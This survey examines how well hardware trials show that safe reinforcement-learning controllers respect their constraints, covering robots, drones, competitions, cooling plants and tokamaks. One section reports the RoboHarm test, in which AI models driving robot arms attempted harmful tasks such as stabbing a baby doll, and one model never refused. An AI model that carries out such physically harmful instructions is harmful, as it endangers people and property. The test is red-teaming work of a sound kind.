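Every simulator leaves something out. It may treat a rubber foot as rigid, or deliver each command instantly when the real robot takes several hundredths of a second. Motors also heat up and gears wear, so the hundredth trial on a robot differs slightly from the first. A physical trial includes these effects and any that nobody thought to model, but a failure can cause physical damage.

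Someone has to reset, recharge and watch a physical robot during trials, so a study may have only five or ten trials per policy, where a simulator could run millions. Nobody can repeat a gust or a slipping foot exactly. Testers also avoid provoking failures that could break the robot or hurt someone, and they often choose a constraint they can violate without doing much harm.

Ten trials without a violation are consistent with a violation rate of up to 26%, and five with a rate of up to 45%. Hardware trials are therefore poor evidence that failures are rare, though they are good at exposing a faulty simulator.

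A policy trained in simulation makes its early mistakes on simulated robots, so hardware trials test only the trained policy. When a policy learns on the physical machine, the violations during training are also part of the result, because they happen on real hardware.

### Policies transferred from simulation

#### SPiDR on a race car and a four-legged robot

The usual way to prepare a policy for a real robot is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physics at random during training. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, tested whether this is enough to keep a constraint on real machines. They compared it with their own method, SPiDR, which also appears in the RobustRLlib comparison. SPiDR replaces the cost c during training with

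c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a)

where v is the variance of the next state that several versions of the simulator predict, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Suppose two versions predict speeds of 1.0 and 1.4 m/s after the same action. The variance is 0.04, so with λ = 45 the action costs an extra 1.8. The policy learns to avoid actions whose outcome depends on details that the simulator may have wrong.

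The team tested each policy in five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Its cost was 1 for each step outside the arena, plus its kinetic energy while inside an obstacle's area, so a gentle touch counted less than a crash. The Go1 had to follow commands for speed and direction. Its cost was 1 for each step in which any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range.

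SPiDR kept its average cost within the limit on both robots. Plain domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both real robots. It also earned less reward on the car, which often overshot the target. With SPiDR, the Go1 completed every trial without falling. With RAMU, an existing robust method, it followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, but RAMU had trained without domain randomisation, which put it at a disadvantage.

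The failure of domain randomisation is the most useful result here because it shows that a policy can satisfy its constraint under many versions of the simulated physics and still violate it when first run on real hardware. Setting a stricter cost limit in simulation did not solve the problem either. The team trained car policies with limits of 7.5 and zero, and both exceeded the intended limit on the real car, partly because the algorithm failed to reach a limit of zero even in training.

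A theorem in SPiDR shows that if a policy's penalised cost stays within the limit in simulation, its expected cost on the real robot will too. The theorem requires the penalty for each action to be at least as large as a multiple of the worst gap between the simulators and reality. Nobody can measure that gap without data from the real robot, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead. A second theorem supports this, but it assumes that reality is close to the average of the simulators, and its bound contains an error term that adding more simulators cannot remove. For instance, if every simulator models the floor as perfectly level, their predictions for a sloped floor will agree but be wrong.

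The choice of λ also needs real trials. As and colleagues advise starting with a large value on the robot and lowering it until the measured cost approaches the limit. On the car they tried values of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 met the limit while still performing well. They argue that the first deployment is safe if the first value is large enough. That is reasonable, but someone has to know in advance how large is enough. New trials with λ fixed would give better evidence about the tuned policy than the trials used for tuning.

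Both constraints are also mild. A joint in the outermost quarter of its range has not reached its mechanical stop, and the car's limit permits light contact. These limits are sensible protection for the robots, but the trials do not show how the method would perform under a hard constraint.

#### A drone that mostly cleared its obstacles

*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the depth of each intrusion into an obstacle. The paper first tests the trained policy in a more detailed simulator, where the deepest intrusion over 100 flights was 97 mm. It suggests training with obstacles enlarged by a corresponding margin.

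The paper reports no intrusions when a tenth of those test cases were run on the real drone. It also reports that the drone reached all 12 goals on a course, with no collisions on 11 legs and an intrusion of up to 8 cm on the other. One violation in 12 legs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 34%. A margin of 10 cm would have covered this intrusion, but the worst of 100 simulated flights is only an estimate of how deep the next intrusion could be.

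#### A humanoid whose filter is gone

Earlier filters check every action while the machine runs. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use a filter only during training and remove it before deployment. Their reasons are that a humanoid has little time for extra calculation and that its estimates of its own position are too noisy for a filter to work well.

The filter uses a control barrier function to correct each unsafe action in the simulator. To encourage the policy to propose safe actions by itself, training also reduces its reward whenever the filter intervenes, with a larger penalty for a larger correction. Yang and colleagues tested this on a simple simulated task in which a disc has to reach a goal without touching obstacles or walls. The table gives the share of 1,000 random layouts in which the disc succeeded.

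| Used in training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Safety term in the reward | – | 91.9% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When tested without the filter, the policy trained with the filter alone did worse than the policy trained without one, because it had learned to rely on the filter to correct its mistakes. Adding the safety term to the reward largely fixed this.

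But removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Without the filter, the combined method did only 0.8 percentage points better than the safety term alone over 1,000 layouts, which could easily be chance. When the team added random errors to the disc's movement, the gap grew to 4.1 points (91.7% against 87.6%), which is better evidence that training with a filter helps.

The theorem in CBF-RL covers the filtered system. For a barrier function h that is positive in safe states, it shows that after k steps of length Δt

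h(q_k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h(q₀) − μ/(αΔt)

Here q is the position, α sets how fast the robot may approach the boundary, and μ is the largest error from treating continuous motion as a series of steps. As k grows, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, so even a filtered system may cross the boundary by up to μ/(αΔt). This amount becomes negligible when the steps are very short.

The proof assumes that every action satisfies the barrier inequality. Only the filter enforces this, so the guarantee no longer applies when the filter is removed. The proof also treats the robot as a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity, which is only a rough model of a walking robot. Without the filter, the policy still has a strong tendency to act safely, but trials are needed to measure how strong it is.

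The hardware trials used a Unitree G1 humanoid. It located obstacles with a depth camera and steered around them even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It could not see the ground but climbed wooden stairs 14 cm high and two kinds of outdoor concrete stairs by sensing the positions and movements of its joints. On 30 cm stairs, a policy trained without the barrier function caught its feet and stumbled, while the CBF-RL policy climbed up and down.

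These results show that the behaviour can transfer to a real humanoid. Yang and colleagues describe and film the runs but do not give the number of attempts, falls or collisions, so the failure rate is unknown. If the real robot failed as often as the simulated disc did without its filter, it would have a 47% chance of completing ten runs without a failure. A better test would be to run the same course at least 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off, and count the failures.

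### Learning on the machine

Vignola and colleagues' race car improved over 75 episodes of real driving, learning under a limit that allowed light contact. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, went further by counting unsafe events while a Franka robot arm learned to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a computer motherboard. An event was unsafe if the arm entered a forbidden area of the board or pressed too hard.

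Their method, SEVI, decides ten times a second whether to trust the policy:

1. The task policy proposes a movement.
2. A second network, the safety critic, estimates the risk that the movement will lead to a violation. It also estimates how much its training data support that estimate.
3. If the risk is above 0.65 or the uncertainty is above 0.45, a separate recovery policy takes over and moves the arm towards safety.
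4. Once the task policy proposes an acceptable movement, it regains control and goes on learning.

The critic calculates its uncertainty as β/(ν(α − 1)), where the network outputs α, β and ν. Halving ν, which represents the strength of the evidence, doubles the uncertainty. A critic that estimated only risk might label an unfamiliar movement safe because its training data included no similar movement that failed.

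The team trained each of six methods in three separate three-hour sessions on the real arm, then tested each final policy in 50 attempts. The table gives averages per session.

| Method | Safety mechanism | Unsafe events in training | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | None | 56 | 71% |
| SAC | None | 49 | 61% |
| SAC-C | Penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| SQRL-style recovery | Recovery policy, risk only | 35 | 68% |
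| SEVI without uncertainty | Recovery policy, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI | Recovery policy, risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

SEVI had the fewest unsafe events and the highest success rate. The most informative comparison is with the version that ignores uncertainty, since both used the same recovery policy. Checking uncertainty roughly halved the number of unsafe events. The standard deviations were four and five events, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only three sessions per version.

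Still, 15 events in three hours is one every 12 minutes. Across all methods and sessions, the comparison produced about 670 unsafe events on real hardware. That many are tolerable with a USB connector but would rule out such an experiment on a machine that works near people.

The count also leaves out the data collection before the sessions began. SEVI's critic learned from demonstrations that included failures, and the team set its two thresholds using 50 successful attempts and 50 failed ones. An operator also guided the arm away from near-failures 200 times to provide examples for the recovery policy. To use SEVI on another machine, an engineer would need a safe way to collect similar data.

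Shithil and Liu tested the critic separately under distribution shift, by adding unfamiliar objects and rearranging the cables. The share of unsafe attempts it detected fell from 82% under familiar conditions to 57% under the changed ones, while the share of safe attempts it passed rose from 86% to 91%. The other critics also did poorly. An ensemble of several networks, a common way to measure uncertainty, detected 43% of unsafe attempts under the same shift.

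This is a weakness in a component meant to recognise unfamiliar situations. The counts in the table come from the training sessions, so they do not show how many unsafe events would occur after such a change. Shithil and Liu state that SEVI cannot guarantee zero violations, because both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data.

The study measures how often the recovery policy intervenes, but it gives no separate count of human interventions during training. An operator who can stop the arm also acts as a safety filter. If the operator stops it just before an accident, the record may show no violation even though the learned system was about to cause one.

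### Competitions with common rules

When each team tests its own method on its own robot, the results are hard to compare. Two competitions gave every team the same task and rules, then ran the best entries on real machines.

#### Racing a small drone

*A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules and results of a contest at the 2022 IROS robotics conference. Teams had to fly a Crazyflie drone through a series of gates without hitting them or any obstacle. They developed their controllers in safe-control-gym, and the organisers then scored the controllers at four simulated levels and on a real drone. Level 0 had no random changes, level 1 varied the drone's mass, and levels 2 and 3 also moved the gates and obstacles.

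A flight counted as successful only if it had no collisions or constraint violations. The fastest successful flight received the most points. The table shows how the three finalists ranked on safety and speed.

| Team | Levels 0 and 1 | Levels 2 and 3 | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| H² | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Ekuflie | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| USTC | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |

No team kept the same rank throughout, and the winner on the real drone had won none of the simulated levels. The rankings changed mainly because of computing time. Ekuflie's controller solved an optimisation problem at every step, and the simulator waited for the answer while the real drone kept flying. The controller completed a course in 10 to 11.5 seconds in the team's own simulations but took about 21 seconds in reality. The competition software warned about slow calculations but did not stop them, and Teetaert and colleagues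 plan to enforce a strict time limit.

USTC's drone was fast but lagged a few seconds behind its simulated counterpart. H² used fairly simple path planning, which needed almost no computing time, and finished in about 11 seconds.

The organisers had first checked their own system by flying seven test controllers 30 times each. The real paths differed from the simulated ones by less than 5 cm on average. This close match on simple controllers did not prevent the ranking from reversing with more demanding ones.

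The competition is weaker evidence about safety than about speed. The organisers compared ten simulated and ten real flights for each finalist, but the scoring rules assessed safety and speed on the last episode of each level. A controller that fails one flight in ten has a 90% chance of passing a one-episode test. That failure rate is realistic, since H² reported a 90% success rate in its own 30 simulated runs. Ekuflie reported collisions in 2% of 100 runs and other constraint violations in 4%.

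It also provides little evidence about RL. All three finalists relied on conventional planning and control, and USTC's neural network only estimated the drone's mass. One participant said that the rules penalised time spent on learning. The drones flew with an established low-level controller and received their positions from a motion-capture system, so the entries never had to keep the drone upright or work out where it was.

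#### Air hockey

The Robot Air Hockey Challenge, held with the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023, used a faster task and attracted more learned controllers. Two industrial Kuka arms play each other across a table. Liu, Günster and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* that the teams trained in an ideal simulator, while the organisers scored them in a modified one with errors in the robot model, noisy readings, disturbances to the puck and gaps in the tracking of the puck.

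Each entry received a score for playing well and a separate penalty score for unsafe behaviour. An episode added three penalty points if the mallet left the table area or moved more than 2 cm from the table's surface, two if a joint exceeded its position limit, one if a joint exceeded its speed limit, and up to two for slow calculations. An entry counted as deployable if it received no more than 500 penalty points over 1,000 episodes.

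That rule is another violation budget, because an arm could drive its mallet out of the permitted zone in 166 of 1,000 episodes and still count as deployable. The winner of the qualifying stage had a playing score of 73.8 and 327.5 penalty points. A baseline built to respect constraints had 33 penalty points, but its playing score was 27.8. One entry had no penalty points and a playing score of 9.5, because it never scored a goal. Another, RL3_polimi, had the third-best playing score but 920 penalty points, which put it below every deployable team.

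Liu, Günster and colleagues also tested which differences between the two simulators mattered. Errors in the arm model had little effect because the arm's feedback controller corrected for them. Lost tracking and disturbances to the puck caused most of the problems. This suggests that varying the robot's mass in a simulator, though an obvious choice, may be the wrong one.

The organisers then ran the policies of the tournament's three best teams on the real arms. They had attached the mallet to a rod designed to cope with entries that broke the constraints, and added a further safety layer between each policy and the arm, which they describe as fundamental to preventing damage. A delay of about 40 ms between observation and movement, which had not existed in the simulator, made damage harder to prevent. A mallet moving at 2 m/s travels 8 cm in that time.

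The entries played two full games, with minor problems such as a flipped mallet. But every team did considerably worse than in simulation, and the organisers had to adjust the controllers by hand. They therefore based the final ranking on the simulated games alone.

Liu, Günster and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their modified simulator closely predicts results on real hardware. Two games after hand-tuning are weak evidence for that. The games also show little about the safety of the learned policies, since the added layer may have prevented many violations. A log of how often the layer intervened would help separate its contribution to safety from that of the policies.

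In both competitions, timing accounted for much of the difference between simulated and real performance. It is also one of the easiest effects to simulate. Testers can measure the delay on the machine, add it to the simulation and reject any command that arrives too late.

### Failure at a harmful task is not safety

The company Robocurve asked AI models to carry out five harmful tasks with a pair of robot arms in RoboHarm, a test it published in September 2026. The tasks included stabbing a baby doll and putting a screwdriver into a toaster. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, the 300 trials covered two general AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and MolmoAct2, a robot model from the research institute Ai2.

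MolmoAct2 completed 6 harmful tasks, compared with 34 for Fable and 60 for Astra, but it never refused. It caused less harm because it was bad at using the arms, and it had also completed none of 100 trials in an earlier test with stationery. A more capable version that also never refused would presumably cause more harm. A tester who counted only completed harmful tasks would miss this and rank MolmoAct2 the safest of the three.

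RoboHarm tests whether a model refuses an instruction, whereas tests of constraint satisfaction concern how a robot carries out a task it is supposed to do. In both cases, a low count of harmful outcomes or constraint violations means little without a success rate on ordinary tasks, because a robot that stays parked can also have a low count.

### Commercial cooling systems

Some RL controllers have run on plant in normal use. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes live experiments by DeepMind and Google with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. The controller ran cooling at two commercial facilities and cut energy use by about 9% at one and 13% at the other.

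Failure here means a building that gets too warm or equipment that runs outside its limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the system's two kinds of constraint. Action constraints limit the commands, and the controller can guarantee them by never considering a forbidden one. Observation constraints limit future sensor readings, such as a temperature, and the controller can only predict whether a command will satisfy them.

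Like the diabetes shield, the controller keeps a safety margin to allow for errors in these predictions. If no command is predicted to stay within the limits by that margin, the building's existing controller takes over.

The constraints hold if the predictions are accurate to within the margin. A heatwave or a fouled heat exchanger could make the predictions wrong just when the plant has the least capacity to spare. But temperatures in a building usually change slowly, so the existing controller, unlike one on a drone about to hit a wall, has a good chance of correcting an error before it causes harm.

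The energy savings show that the controller was useful, but they don't measure its safety. To judge that, an operator would need to know how many hours the learned controller was in charge, how often a reading exceeded its limit and how often the existing controller took over. The last figure is especially important because, if the existing controller ran the plant whenever conditions were difficult, it would deserve much of the credit for safe operation. According to the survey, the evidence also comes from two live experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

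Sources disagree about whether the better-known system in Google's data centres uses RL. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes an RL algorithm that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts the effects of possible actions and chooses the most efficient one that meets the safety constraints. The economics survey does not count it as confirmed RL without a public primary source, because a system that predicts and then optimises could equally be conventional predictive control. If it is predictive control, years of good operation would not show that a learned policy is safe.

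The power-systems review lists other industrial cases. One is a gas turbine controller that Siemens Energy developed with DEWA, Dubai's electricity and water utility. Another is the cooling of telecommunications equipment for the Canadian company TELUS, where the agents trained on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a particular installation. Training on a twin prevents violations during exploration from happening on the real equipment, but the result depends on how accurate the twin is.

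### Tokamak plasma

A tokamak is a machine for fusion research that holds a hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. A controller adjusts the currents in the surrounding coils to keep the plasma in the right position and shape. Degrave and colleagues introduced an RL controller for this task in *Nature* in 2022.

*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) builds on that work with new experiments on TCV, a tokamak at EPFL in Switzerland. It identifies lower accuracy, persistent errors and long training for each new task as drawbacks of the earlier RL controllers compared with conventional ones. In simulation, the new version improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% and cut training time to a third or less. The experiments on TCV supported the simulated results.

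These are measures of performance. The plasma's shape can become more accurate on average even if a coil current still exceeds its limit in an occasional discharge (a single run of the machine). Each discharge is a separate trial, so a safety record would give the number of discharges under learned control and the share that ended early or broke a limit.

Fallback control is also much harder for a plasma than for a building. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that plasma instabilities can grow within milliseconds, far too fast for a person to step in. It describes a controller trained in a simulator and integrated into the existing control system of DIII-D, an American tokamak. The controller works directly from magnetic sensor readings, whereas conventional shape control first uses them to reconstruct the plasma's state.

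The title of *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) indicates that work of this kind continues on other machines. Placing a learned controller inside an established control system lets engineers keep protections that do not depend on the policy. But a conventional controller can stabilize the plasma only if the plasma is still controllable at handover. Engineers can find this limit in simulation by switching controllers later and later in a growing instability, and then set the handover well before the first failure.
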